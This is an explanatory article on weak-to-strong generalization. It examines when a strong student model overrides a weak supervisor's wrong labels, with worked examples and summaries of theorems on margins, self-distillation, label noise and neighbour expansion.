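# Supervisor confidence in wrong answers and whether strong students override them

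## What it means for a strong student to override a weak supervisor

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable machine learning model trains on the answers of a less capable one and ends up more accurate than that model. The less capable model is the weak supervisor (some papers say teacher), and its predictions serve as the training labels. The more capable model is the strong student. Some of the labels are wrong, and the training data doesn't mark which ones. The student can therefore be more accurate than the supervisor only if it answers differently on some of the items the supervisor got wrong. An answer that differs from the supervisor's is an override. Students override some mistakes and copy others, and one intuitive hypothesis is that the supervisor's confidence in a mistake determines which happens.

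Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI devised the experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for a problem they could not study directly. Developers steer language models largely by having people rate their outputs. That works while people can tell good output from bad, but it becomes less reliable once a model writes, say, a million lines of intricate code. To study that situation early, the researchers used a small model in place of the human and a much larger model in place of the superhuman system.

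### The experiment

The researchers start with a task for which they have the true answers and split the data in half, keeping items that share a question on the same side. To make the weak supervisor, they take a small model pretrained on large amounts of text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on one task, using the first half and its true labels. They then run the supervisor on the second half and fine-tune a large pretrained model on its predictions instead of the true labels. This large model is the strong student. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels and use its accuracy as the ceiling, which shows how well the large model does with proper supervision.

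Burns and colleagues tested this with models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They used 22 language tasks, chess puzzles, and a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. They converted every language task to yes-or-no questions with balanced classes, so that guessing scores 50%. For example, a multiple-choice science question becomes several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer, and the model judges whether that answer is right.

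The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out as a formula:

PGR = (student's performance − supervisor's performance) / (ceiling − supervisor's performance)

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 for a student no better than its supervisor, 1 for a student that reaches the ceiling set by training the same model on correct labels, and negative for a student that does worse than its supervisor. With plain fine-tuning, without additions such as a loss term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own answers, nearly every student in the OpenAI study beat its supervisor. On the language tasks, PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess, it ranged from about zero with the smallest supervisors to more than 0.4 when student and supervisor were close in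 size. On the preference data, it was usually around 0.1.

Researchers still use the same set-up and the same score. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters as the supervisor and one with 4 billion as the student. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a preference dataset and reached a best PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents working on the same problem reached 0.97. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas at production scale, the gain was within the noise.

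PGR can mislead anyone counting overrides because it measures from the supervisor's performance, and so includes abilities the student had before it saw any weak labels. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) measures from the untrained student instead, which can give a very different result. In one of its multiple-choice comparisons, averaged over five benchmarks, the supervisor scored 43.1%. The student scored 73.8% with no training, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, and 81.2% after training on true ones. The PGR is 0.83, yet the weak labels recovered only 12% of the improvement that true labels brought. Presumably, most of the student's disagreements with its supervisor existed before training, and training failed to remove them.

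Burns and colleagues also caution that today's students, including their own, may outperform a weak supervisor more easily than a future system would on questions no human has answered. The pretraining text for today's students contains a great deal of human-level work, probably including questions much like the test questions.

### Why the student does not simply copy

According to the OpenAI study, a student trained on unlimited weakly labeled data should learn to imitate its supervisor perfectly, for a PGR of zero. Real runs can leave room for overrides because they use limited data and make only a few passes over it. Theorists usually assume the student has some further advantage. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the common ones: greater capacity than the teacher, heavier or different regularization (roughly, pressure toward simpler solutions),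 or a training run that stops before the student has learned all the teacher's errors.

A weak supervisor is a fixed function of its input, as Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) stress in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. It gives the same input the same label every time, right or wrong, so its errors can have a pattern that a student can learn. Averaging therefore doesn't explain how a student overrides its supervisor, though it could if the errors were random flips, like typing mistakes.

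Their paper also calls the good outcome pseudolabel correction, meaning that, on inputs the supervisor labelled, the student is more accurate than the labels it learned from. How to interpret an override depends on whether the input was in the student's training set. If it was, the student was trained on the wrong label and still answered differently. If the input is new, the student never saw the wrong label, so repeating the error means it has learned the supervisor's general tendency to make it.

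### Two errors, one at 0.55 and one at 0.95

Confidence is the probability that the supervisor assigns to the answer it chooses. The margin is that probability minus the runner-up's. With two possible answers and confidence *w*, the runner-up has probability 1 − *w*, so the margin is 2*w* − 1 and each number determines the other. With more than two answers, the same confidence can go with different margins. For example, a supervisor that puts 0.40 on its chosen chess move has a margin of 0.05 if the runner-up has 0.35, but 0.35 if the runner-up has 0.05.

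Suppose the supervisor answers "yes" to two yes-or-no items whose true answer is "no". Its confidence is 0.55 on one (a margin of 0.10) and 0.95 on the other (a margin of 0.90). Which of these mistakes should we expect the student to copy?

The effect of a supervisor's confidence depends partly on the type of label the student receives. Suppose the supervisor wrongly answers "yes" to two questions, with 55% confidence on one and 95% on the other. Hard labels include only the chosen answer, so the student receives "yes" for both, and confidence could affect it only indirectly. Soft labels include the probabilities. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for their language tasks and hard labels for chess, where the label was the move the supervisor rated most likely. With soft labels, the low-confidence error seems easier to override, because a student whose probability of "yes" is six points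 below the label already answers "no". On the other question, its probability would have to be more than 45 points below the label.

Calibration seems to point the same way. A supervisor is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with its actual accuracy, at every level of confidence *c*:

P(the answer is correct, given confidence *c*) = *c*

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) uses the word in this sense. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives a small example in which a calibrated model gets seven of ten answers right at confidence 0.7, and a model that gets only four right is miscalibrated at that level. A label at 0.95 from a calibrated supervisor is therefore right nineteen times in twenty, and following such labels is a good policy for anyone who cannot see the truth. But that rate describes the labels as a group, and the item in the example is the one in twenty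 that the supervisor gets wrong. Calibration gives the rate of confident errors, but it doesn't show which items they are or whether the student has other grounds for answering "no". Real supervisors may also be miscalibrated. Uzunoğlu and colleagues warn that on complex tasks, scores based on a model's outputs often give high trust to confident errors.

The notion of an override is also somewhat crude, because it depends only on which answer gets the highest probability. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with pairs of models. If one model splits its probability 0.49 to 0.51 between two answers and another splits it 0.51 to 0.49, they give opposite answers even though they hardly differ. Two models that assign 0.99 and 0.51 to the same answer differ a lot, but both choose that answer. Similarly, a student that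 assigns 0.55 to a wrong answer its supervisor gave 0.95 has resisted a good deal of the error, but this doesn't count as an override.

### A thousand items

The override rate is the share of the supervisor's errors on which the student gives a different answer. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 yes-or-no items and gets 700 right. The student overrides 120 of the 300 errors, an override rate of 40%. It also contradicts 35 of the 700 correct labels, or 5%. Because each item has only two possible answers, the student is right when it overrides an error and wrong when it contradicts a correct label. It gets 665 + 120 = 785 items right, or 78.5%. It agrees with the supervisor on 665 correct labels and 180 wrong ones, or 84.5% of all items. If the ceiling is 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (78.5 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.425.

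The override rate alone would not have revealed any of this. Here is the same supervisor with four possible students, the one just described in the top row:

| Errors overridden (of 300) | Correct labels contradicted (of 700) | Accuracy | Agreement | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 35 | 78.5% | 84.5% | 0.425 |
| 120 | 120 | 70.0% | 76.0% | 0 |
| 200 | 115 | 78.5% | 68.5% | 0.425 |
| 60 | 95 | 66.5% | 84.5% | −0.175 |

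The student that contradicts 120 correct labels has the same 40% override rate as the original student but gains no accuracy. The one that overrides 200 errors looks far better at resisting mistakes, but it also contradicts so many correct labels that its accuracy is no higher. The student in the bottom row agrees with the supervisor as often as the original student does, but after training it is less accurate than its supervisor.

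In general, let *a* be the supervisor's accuracy, *r* the override rate on errors and *c* the rate at which the student contradicts correct labels. With two answers, the student's gain over the supervisor is

(1 − *a*)*r* − *a**c*

For the student to be more accurate than the supervisor, *r* must exceed *c* by a factor of more than *a*/(1 − *a*). That factor is about 2.3 when the supervisor is 70% accurate and 9 when it is 90% accurate, so indiscriminate disagreement hurts the student's accuracy much more when the supervisor is good. A study that reports override rates has to report both *r* and *c*, because a method can raise *r* just by making the student disagree more often.

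If a paper on a two-answer task omits the shares of overridden errors and spoiled correct labels, a reader can often calculate them from the supervisor's accuracy, the student's accuracy and their agreement on the same items. In the original example, the student gains 8.5 points and disagrees with the supervisor on 15.5% of items. Half the sum of these figures is 12.0%, the share of overridden errors, and half the difference is 3.5%, the share of spoiled correct labels. This calculation doesn't work with more than two answers, because an override may replace one wrong answer with another. If only 80 of the 120 overrides were correct, the student's accuracy would be 74.5% and PGR would be 0.225, but the override rate and agreement would stay the same.

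Overriding 40% of the supervisor's errors looks like substantial copying, because a model that was right 78.5% of the time and whose mistakes were unrelated to the supervisor's would override 78.5% of them. But hard items tend to be hard for any model, so the ceiling model, which is trained on true labels, gives a fairer comparison. If it also gets 70 of those 300 items wrong, a student that fails on those 70 may not be copying the supervisor.

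The example also shows why a single override rate isn't enough to determine whether the supervisor's confidence affects which errors the student overrides. Suppose the supervisor is calibrated and its confidence is always either 0.55 or 0.95. To be right on 700 items, it must give 625 labels at 0.55 and 375 at 0.95, so about 281 of its errors are at the lower level and only about 19 at the higher. The student's 120 overrides could all be of low-confidence errors, or they could include all 19 confident errors and 101 of the others, and the overall rate would be 40% in both cases. Distinguishing these cases requires counting overrides separately at each confidence level, with a large test set because confident errors are so rare.

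### Three explanations

Whether a student copies or overrides a supervisor's error may depend on the supervisor's margin, the gap between the probabilities it gives to the wrong answer and to the runner-up. The larger the margin, the further the student has to move from the supervisor's label to answer differently. It may also depend on nearby inputs that the supervisor labelled correctly. Lang and colleagues argue that, in classification, a student that treats similar inputs alike cannot fit a mistake without also getting nearby correct labels wrong. This requires the data to have what they call expansion, meaning that sets of wrongly labelled inputs have enough correctly labelled neighbours. A third possible factor is whether the student can reproduce the error. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, a study of linear students under squared loss, Li and Cai (2026) write that a student inherits the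 parts of the supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest.

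## The view that the supervisor's margin on its error decides

The case for the margin rests on how a student learns from soft labels when it can't tell inputs apart. If several inputs look the same to the student, it has to give them all the same probabilities, and training brings those probabilities to the average of the labels. A label that puts 0.95 on the wrong answer adds more to that answer's average probability than a label that puts 0.55 on it.

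### Averaging as a weighted vote

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss. If a label puts probability *q* on the true answer to a yes-or-no question and the student puts *p* on it, the loss is

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

The label enters this formula only as a multiplier, so when a group of inputs all get the same *p*, their total loss depends on the labels only through their average. The loss is lowest when *p* equals that average.

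Now take a group of inputs that share one true answer and that the student cannot distinguish. The supervisor is wrong on a share *e* of them, always with confidence *w*, and right on the rest with confidence *r* (here a confidence, rather than the override rate). A wrong label leaves 1 − *w* for the true answer, so the student's probability for the true answer is

*e*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *e*)*r*

The student answers correctly if this is above one half. Subtracting one half from every label and doubling turns the condition into

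*e*(2*w* − 1) < (1 − *e*)(2*r* − 1)

Each side is a share of the labels multiplied by their margin. The average works like a vote weighted by margin, so an error at 0.95 confidence counts nine times as much as an error at 0.55.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much this can matter. Let the supervisor be wrong on 60% of the group and right on the rest at confidence 0.9. If its errors are at 0.6, the student's probability for the true answer is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.60, and it corrects every error even though most of the labels were wrong. If the errors are at 0.95, the probability is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.39, and the student copies them all, and also gets the other 40% wrong. The switch comes at a confidence of about 0.77. With the correct labels still at 0.9, the condition gives these limits:

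| Supervisor's confidence in its errors | Share of errors below which the student corrects them |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 89% |
| 0.60 | 80% |
| 0.70 | 67% |
| 0.80 | 57% |
| 0.90 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 47% |

This is about the best case for the margin as an explanation, but even here an error's margin doesn't determine whether the student overrides it. A student that can't tell the inputs in a group apart gives them all the same answer, so it corrects every error in the group or none. For example, a group of ten such inputs might have seven labelled correctly at 0.9 confidence, two wrongly at 0.55 and one wrongly at 0.95. Weighted by margin, the correct labels total 5.6 and the errors 1.1, so the student overrides all three errors, including the one at 0.95. If another group of ten has three labels right at 0.9, six wrong at 0.95 and one wrong at 0.55, the student copies all seven errors, including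 the one at 0.55. Confidence predicts overrides well only if the errors within a group tend to have similar confidence, or if the student can partly tell the inputs apart and so gives each input's own label some extra weight.

With more than two possible answers, the student averages the probabilities for each answer, and the true answer must have the highest average. The harm from an error therefore depends on the gap between the probabilities of the wrong answer and the true one, which equals the supervisor's margin only when the true answer is the runner-up. For example, if a supervisor gives 0.40 to its chosen chess move, 0.35 to another bad move and 0.05 to the best move, its margin is 0.05, but the best move is 0.35 behind. Errors do less harm, however, when they are spread over different wrong answers, because the misplaced probability is then divided among them.

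### Where low-margin errors come from

The condition takes the margins as given, but a supervisor's low confidence in a mistake usually has a cause. In a very simple model, that cause is the same kind of averaging.

This example is again only an illustration. The true label of every input in a group is +1, but 20% are mislabeled −1, so the average label is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A model gives each input a score, which is (1 − *s*) times the input's own label plus *s* times the group average. At *s* = 0 the model memorizes its labels, and at *s* = 1 it gives the whole group the same score. The sign of the score is the model's answer, and its size is the margin. The teacher applies this rule to the original labels, and the student applies it to the teacher's scores.

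With *s* = 0.4, the teacher scores a mislabelled input 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0.6 = −0.36. That is a wrong answer with a margin of 0.36, or a confidence of 0.68. The student starts from this score and reaches 0.6 × (−0.36) + 0.4 × 0.6 = +0.024, which is barely right. With *s* = 0.2, the teacher's wrong answer is more confident and the student keeps it:

| Smoothing | Mislabelled input: teacher | Mislabelled input: student | Correctly labelled input: teacher | Correctly labelled input: student |
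|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0.4 | −0.36 | +0.024 | 0.84 | 0.744 |
| *s* = 0.2 | −0.68 | −0.424 | 0.92 | 0.856 |

Each pass leaves the group average at 0.6 and shrinks every input's distance from it by a factor of 1 − *s*. The mislabelled inputs start 1.6 below the average. Two passes at *s* = 0.4 bring them to 0.576 below, just enough to change the answer. Two passes at *s* = 0.2 leave them 1.024 below, and correcting them would take five. The correctly labelled inputs also move toward the average, so the student becomes less confident where the teacher was already right.

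In this model the teacher's margin is small because the labels of similar inputs have already pulled it most of the way to the right answer. The student adds one more pull in the same direction. This makes the margin informative, since it records how far the first pull went. (It is informative only if the student receives it: a teacher that passed on just its answers would hand the student the original labels again, and the student would score the error −0.36 as before.)

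But the margin here is as much an effect as a cause. If the teacher smooths with *s* = 0.4 and the student only with *s* = 0.2, the teacher's margin on the error is still 0.36, but the student moves the score only to −0.168 and copies the mistake. If both smooth with *s* = 0.4 but 25% of the labels are wrong, the teacher's score on a mislabelled input hardly changes, to −0.40, but the student's score is −0.04, so it again copies the mistake. Whether the student overrides an error with a given margin therefore depends on how strongly the student smooths and on the labels around the error. The expansion condition of Lang and colleagues directly concerns those surrounding labels.

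### Theorems on self-distillation

*Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise* (Jeong and Chung, 2024) proves a version of this for any number of classes. It studies self-distillation, where the student has the same architecture as the teacher, so it is not a strong student in the weak-to-strong sense. Both are linear classifiers with the same training inputs and regularization, and they use fixed features, which are the numbers a frozen pretrained network computes from an input. The teacher trains on labels that are partly wrong, and the student trains on the teacher's soft labels. Further students may follow, each trained on the previous student's soft labels.

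The proof needs some strong assumptions. The similarity between two different inputs depends only on their true classes, and it is higher within a class than between classes. The classes are the same size. Jeong and Chung also replace the softmax, the function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, with a linear approximation. After *t* rounds, counting the teacher as round one, the output for a training input is then

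*p*ᵗ × (the label it came with) + (*q*ᵗ − *p*ᵗ) × (the average label in its true class) + (1 − *q*ᵗ) × (equal probability for every class)

The numbers *p* and *q* lie between 0 and 1, with *p* smaller than *q*, and depend on the regularization, the amount of data and the similarities. The smoothing example is the case *q* = 1 and *p* = 1 − *s*. Given unlimited data, the model of round *t* classifies everything correctly if, in each class, the share of correct labels exceeds the share of any particular wrong label by more than

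1 / ((*q*/*p*)ᵗ − 1)

In the smoothing example, the correct share leads by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. At *s* = 0.4, the teacher would need a lead of 1.5, which is impossible, while the student would need 0.5625, which the labels' lead narrowly exceeds. At *s* = 0.2, the student would need a lead of 1.78.

The formula compares the correct label with one wrong label at a time, so the correct label doesn't need a majority. If 80% of the labels in a ten-class problem are wrong but spread evenly, the correct label still has 20% against about 9% for each of the others. But if its lead over a wrong label is too small, the student copies every error of that kind. Since *q* is generally below 1, more rounds eventually stop helping, because the third term gradually takes over and the output drifts toward equal probability for every class. The published version, *Rethinking Self-Distillation* (2025), describes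 the averaging more generally, using a matrix of how similar each pair of inputs is.

Jeong and Chung also study a student trained without the margin. They give the teacher's two most probable labels a probability of one half each and train the student on those. Under their assumptions, the true label is always one of the two as long as it is more common in its class than any particular wrong label. The student then corrects every error, however small the true label's lead. When the teacher is wrong in this model, the right answer is its second choice, and only the margin in favour of the wrong answer keeps an ordinary student from finding it. This is the most direct theoretical argument for the margin view that I know of.

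The measured gains are much smaller than the theorem predicts. Jeong and Chung trained linear classifiers on features from a pretrained network, using CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. With 85% of the training labels replaced at random, the teacher classified 35.3% of the test images correctly, an ordinary student 38.3%, and a student trained on the teacher's top two labels 42.2%. With 70% replaced, the figures were 51.2%, 52.9% and 52.0%, so hiding the margin was slightly worse than passing it on. Images in a real class aren't all equally similar to each other, which may be why no student came close to full correction.

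For two classes, Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, had already worked out how much label noise a student can remove. They too use linear classifiers on fixed features, with the same inputs and regularization for teacher and student. All inputs of one class have the same similarity *c* to each other, and inputs of different classes have similarity zero. A random fraction of the labels, the same in both classes and below one half, is flipped. Let there be 2*n* training inputs, let *λ* be the strength of the regularization, and define

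*k* = (1 − *c*) / (8*nλ*)

A large *k* means that the classifier can easily fit individual labels, because inputs of the same class differ a lot or because the regularization is weak. For *k* between 0.10 and 0.54 and unlimited data, Das and Sanghavi prove that the student gets everything right while the teacher repeats every flipped label, provided that the flipped fraction lies above both (1.08 − *k*)/2.08 and (1 + *k*)/3.7 and below

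1 − 0.51(1 + *k*)² / (1 + 2*k*)

At *k* = 0.3, this range of noise runs from 37.5% to 46.1%. Below it the teacher needs no correcting, and above it the student copies all the teacher's errors.

In this theorem, the teacher is very unsure of its errors. To a first approximation, a classifier in this setting gives an input's own label a weight of *k*/(1 + *k*) and the class average the rest, which is the smoothing rule with *s* = 1/(1 + *k*). At *k* = 0.3 and 40% flipped labels, this puts the teacher's confidence in its errors at about 0.54. Confidence on correctly labelled inputs drops from about 0.69 in the teacher to 0.62 in the student, an instance of the trade-off between accuracy and confidence that Das and Sanghavi point out. Over the whole range their theorem covers, the same approximation never puts the teacher's confidence in a corrected error above about 0.63. So the theorem fits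 the margin view, but it doesn't compare unsure errors with confident ones. The teacher gives all the mislabelled inputs of a class the same score, and their margin can change only if the noise, the similarity or the regularization changes.

Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, come closer to the weak-to-strong set-up. Their student has no access to true labels and trains on new inputs labelled by a teacher of unknown form. They keep Das and Sanghavi's similarity assumption, which they note Jeong and Chung checked on six image datasets. The teacher gives hard labels and has the same error rate in both classes. Dang and colleagues prove that the student copies all of the teacher's errors when the error rate is between a certain threshold and 50%. In that range, correctly labelled neighbours still outnumber wrongly labelled ones,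 but their lead is too small to outweigh the input's own label.

They then train another student on this student's soft labels. The new student's threshold is higher, though still below 50%. At *k* = 0.3, the linear approximation puts the threshold at about 35% for the first student and 47% for the second. Above 50%, the averaging becomes harmful. If the regularization strength stays fixed as the data grow, both students end up with 0% accuracy because the wrong labels outnumber the right ones everywhere.

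That last result shows a difference between these theorems and the weighted vote. In the vote, a student could correct a group in which 60% of the labels were wrong, because the supervisor was less sure of its errors than of its correct answers. Smoothing can't produce such labels from a mostly mislabelled group, because it makes the individual labels less extreme but leaves the group's average on the wrong side. A supervisor that is wrong about most of a group can be unsure enough for the student to correct it only if its uncertainty comes from somewhere else, such as true labels it saw in training for other kinds of input. None of these theorems covers that case, although it is the one in which the margin would matter most.

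Some evidence also suggests that the margin is not the main factor. Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, analyse a linear classifier on two noisy clouds of points, with several rounds of self-distillation and well-tuned settings. They find that most of the improvement comes from hard labels, which remove noise from the training data, and that the gains are largest on datasets of moderate size. A hard label contains no margin, so something else must account for most of the improvement in that setting.

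### A student that makes up for too little regularization

A regression model predicts a number rather than choosing an answer, so there is no margin or override. The same repeated smoothing still happens, and its limits are easier to see. Das and Sanghavi show this for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. The penalty shrinks what the teacher learns in each direction of the data, most strongly in directions where the inputs vary little. A student trained on the teacher's predictions with the same penalty shrinks everything a second time, which removes more of the noise in the original labels but also more of the signal. In their classification experiments, students trained only on the teacher's predictions gained nothing when the original labels were clean, and gained more as the share of corrupted labels grew.

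Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ask when the second round of shrinking helps. Their teacher is a ridge regression trained on noisy labels, and their student is another ridge regression trained on the teacher's predictions for new inputs. The inputs are random Gaussian vectors with no preferred direction, and the numbers of examples and dimensions grow in proportion. In this setting, the best penalty for the teacher equals the variance of the label noise times the number of dimensions, divided by the number of the teacher's examples. With 500 dimensions, 2,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, that is 0.25.

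No student of this kind can beat a teacher whose penalty is at or above this value. A teacher with a smaller penalty has fitted some of the noise, and the student can do better by removing it. When there are more examples than dimensions, any sufficiently small penalty works for the student. When there are fewer, the student has lost some information about the teacher's predictions and needs a penalty in a middle range, which may not exist.

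The condition on the teacher matters for the margin view because a heavy penalty also makes a classifier unsure. Such a teacher has small margins everywhere, on its errors and on its correct answers, and another round of smoothing has nothing useful left to remove. An experiment by Dang and colleagues on CIFAR-100 shows a similar pattern in classification. They gave 20% of the training images the label of a similar class, trained a teacher on those labels, and trained a student on the teacher's soft labels with the same penalty:

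| Penalty | Teacher's test accuracy | Student's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 52.9% | 55.0% |
| 0.01 | 54.0% | 57.3% |
| 0.1 | 57.7% | 47.3% |
| 1 | 35.9% | 2.3% |

The student beats a teacher with a light penalty but does much worse than one with a heavy penalty. Part of that shortfall comes from the student using the heavy penalty too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher's low confidence. It does show that low confidence in the labels is not enough for a student to improve on them.

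Dang and colleagues could still make use of the weaker students by combining their predictions with the teacher's. At a penalty of 0.1, the best combination reached 59.0% by giving the student a large negative weight, in effect moving away from the student's answers. But they also prove, for regression, that finding the best weight requires some true labels, because the teacher's predictions and unlabelled inputs are not enough to determine it. A student with only weak labels has the same difficulty, because it can't work out from them whether its supervisor smoothed too little or too much.

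### When student and supervisor have different representations

Das and Sanghavi give teacher and student the same features, as do Jeong and Chung. Dang and colleagues don't specify the teacher's form in their classification theorems, but they assume that its errors are spread evenly over inputs that are equally similar in the student's features. A strong student almost by definition represents inputs differently from its supervisor, so the supervisor's margin may no longer predict the student's answer.

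The averaging condition still holds if each group consists of inputs that the student can't tell apart. But the supervisor's margin reflects which inputs the supervisor treats as similar, and the student may group them differently. The student can therefore correct a more confident error and copy a less confident one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a student smooths with *s* = 0.5. The supervisor scores one error −0.68, and in the student's representation that input belongs to a group with an average score of +0.9. The student's score is 0.5 × (−0.68) + 0.5 × 0.9 = +0.11, so it corrects the error. The supervisor scores another error only −0.36, but the student groups that input with others that average −0.1. The student's score is 0.5 × (−0.36) + 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.23, so it copies the error.

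A finer representation can make copying more likely. If the student can separate the supervisor's errors from the correctly labelled inputs, the errors form their own group, with *e* = 1. The right-hand side of the condition is then zero, so no error meets it, not even one at 0.51. For example, a supervisor that always misjudges sarcastic reviews gives a student that recognizes sarcasm a consistent pattern to learn. A student that couldn't distinguish sarcastic reviews from the others would average the supervisor's labels across both, which would protect it from copying the errors.

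Different representations can also help the student in ways that have little to do with the supervisor's confidence. Moniri and Hassani model a better pretrained student as a ridge regression with a lighter penalty along one direction, representing something it learned in pretraining. The closer this direction is to the true one, the lower the student's error compared with an ordinary student's. With enough overlap, the student can beat a teacher whose penalty is at or above the best value, which an ordinary student cannot do. In their simulations with an optimally regularized teacher, students with little overlap always did worse than the teacher, while students with more overlap did better than the teacher at some settings of the student's penalty.

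In their nonlinear example, the target is the sum of an easy part, which is specific to the task, and a hard part, which many tasks share. They compare this to holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, where the easy part is vocabulary and grammar and the hard part is logical reasoning. The teacher is a small neural network that starts from random weights and learns the easy part but not the hard one in one training step. The student has already learned the hard part in pretraining, and it keeps that part while learning the easy one in a single step on the teacher's labels.

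In Moniri and Hassani's account, the teacher errs because it never learned part of the target, and the student does better because it had learned that part before training on the teacher's labels. The size of the teacher's margin plays no role in the argument. They prove only that the student's weights retain both parts of the target, not that its error is lower, and they warn that longer training on the teacher's labels could make the student forget the part the teacher never learned.

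## The view that correctly labelled neighbours decide

When a supervisor passes on only its answers, the student has no margins to average, yet it still corrects some of the supervisor's mistakes. Lang and colleagues look for the explanation in the labels on similar inputs. Suppose the supervisor calls a negative film review positive because it contains the word "incredible". A student that gives the same answer to any two reviews with nearly the same meaning can copy this mistake only by also calling the review's paraphrases positive. If the supervisor correctly labelled many of those paraphrases negative, copying the mistake would mean contradicting all of those labels.

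The theory covers classification with hard labels in the weak-to-strong setting. The supervisor can be a small language model or a crude rule, as long as it always gives the same input the same label.

### How a neighbour can force an override

Suppose 100 inputs share one true answer, and the supervisor labels 80 of them correctly and 20 wrongly. After training, the student is right on 72 of the 80, and 15 of the 20 mislabelled inputs are neighbours of at least one of those 72. If the student always answers neighbours alike, it is also right on those 15, so it can copy at most 5 of the supervisor's errors. Including the 8 correctly labelled inputs it gets wrong, the student makes at most 13 errors, compared with the supervisor's 20.

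To turn this into a theorem, Lang and colleagues define the neighbourhood *N*(*x*) as the set of inputs that count as similar to *x*. It could contain everything within a certain distance of *x* in some representation or, for text, all fluent paraphrases of *x*. The only requirement is symmetry, so if *x* is a neighbour of *x*′, then *x*′ is a neighbour of *x*.

A student *f* is robust at *x* if it gives all the neighbours of *x* the same answer as *x*. More generally, it is *η*-robust at *x* if

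P(*f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*), for a random neighbour *x*′ of *x*) ≤ *η*

Expansion describes how well neighbour links connect two sets of inputs, *A* and *B*. The data satisfy (*c*, *q*)-expansion on (*A*, *B*) if every subset *U* of *B* with P(*U* | *B*) > *q* also has

P(*N*(*U*) | *A*) > *c* · P(*U* | *B*)

Expansion means that if a subset makes up a share of *B* larger than *q*, its neighbours make up more than *c* times that share of *A*. For correcting labels, *B* is the correctly labelled inputs of one class and *A* is the mislabelled inputs of that class. In the example, *U* is the 72 inputs, which are 90% of *B*, and their neighbours make up 75% of *A*, so *c* can't be higher than the ratio of the two, 0.83. The theorem requires expansion only for sets on which some possible student would be both right and robust.

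Expansion can also be absent. When a supervisor mislabels every sarcastic review, for example, its errors have no correctly labelled neighbours, because paraphrases of sarcastic reviews are still sarcastic. The theory then gives no reason to expect the student to override those errors.

### Theorems 4.1 and B.1

For one true class, let *α* be the supervisor's error rate, which the theorems assume is below one half. Let *d* be the share of labels that the student disagrees with, *m* the share of inputs that it gets wrong, and *b* the share at which it isn't robust. Theorem 4.1 is

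*m* ≤ *d* + *α*(1 − 3*c*/2) + 2*αb*/(1 − 2*α*)

If expansion and robustness were ignored, the bound would be *d* + *α*, because a student that disagrees with the labels on a share *d* of inputs can add at most *d* to the labels' error rate. Expansion lowers the bound by 1.5*αc*. The last term raises it to account for inputs where the student answers some neighbours differently, since the argument doesn't hold there. The theorem requires *q* to be below ¾(1 − 2*α*), and it covers only students that disagree with the labels or lack robustness on a share of inputs no larger than (1 − *α* + 3*αc*)/4.

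Theorem B.1, in the paper's appendix, is tighter:

*m* ≤ (*d* − *α*(2*c*′ − 1) + 2*αbc*′) / (1 − 2*αc*′), where *c*′ = *c*/(1 − *α* + *αc*)

Here the share of inputs with a disagreement or a lack of robustness may be as high as 1 − *q* − *α*.

The main steps are short when there are two possible answers and the student is robust everywhere. Let *u* be the override rate on the supervisor's errors and *g* the share of correct labels that the student contradicts. Then

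*m* = (1 − *α*)*g* + *α*(1 − *u*)

*d* = (1 − *α*)*g* + *αu*

Subtracting one from the other gives *m* = *d* + *α* − 2*αu*, so for a given amount of disagreement, more overrides mean fewer mistakes. Expansion gives a lower bound on the override rate. Since the student is right on a share 1 − *g* of the correctly labelled inputs, it must be right on at least *c*(1 − *g*) of the mislabelled ones. In terms of the student's overall accuracy, this bound becomes *u* ≥ *c*′(1 − *m*). Substituting it into the equation for *m* and solving for *m* gives Theorem B.1.

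In the example, *α* is 0.20 and *c* is 0.83. The student contradicts 8 correct labels and 15 wrong ones, so *d* is 0.23. Theorem 4.1 limits the student's error to 18%, and Theorem B.1 gives 13%, the same figure found by counting.

Both bounds improve as the student agrees *more* with its flawed labels, which looks odd at first. But a robust student can't agree with all of them when the data expand, because its correct answers carry over to mislabelled neighbours. Once it has made those forced overrides, any further disagreement is likely to be with correct labels. Theorem B.1 guarantees that a robust student beats its supervisor whenever

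*d* < 2*αc*′(1 − *α*)

In the example this limit is 0.28.

The theorems take *d* as given, so they don't predict a student's behaviour from the labels alone. A student could satisfy the robustness requirement by being wrong about a mislabelled input and all its neighbours. It would then disagree with the neighbours' correct labels, which would raise the bound.

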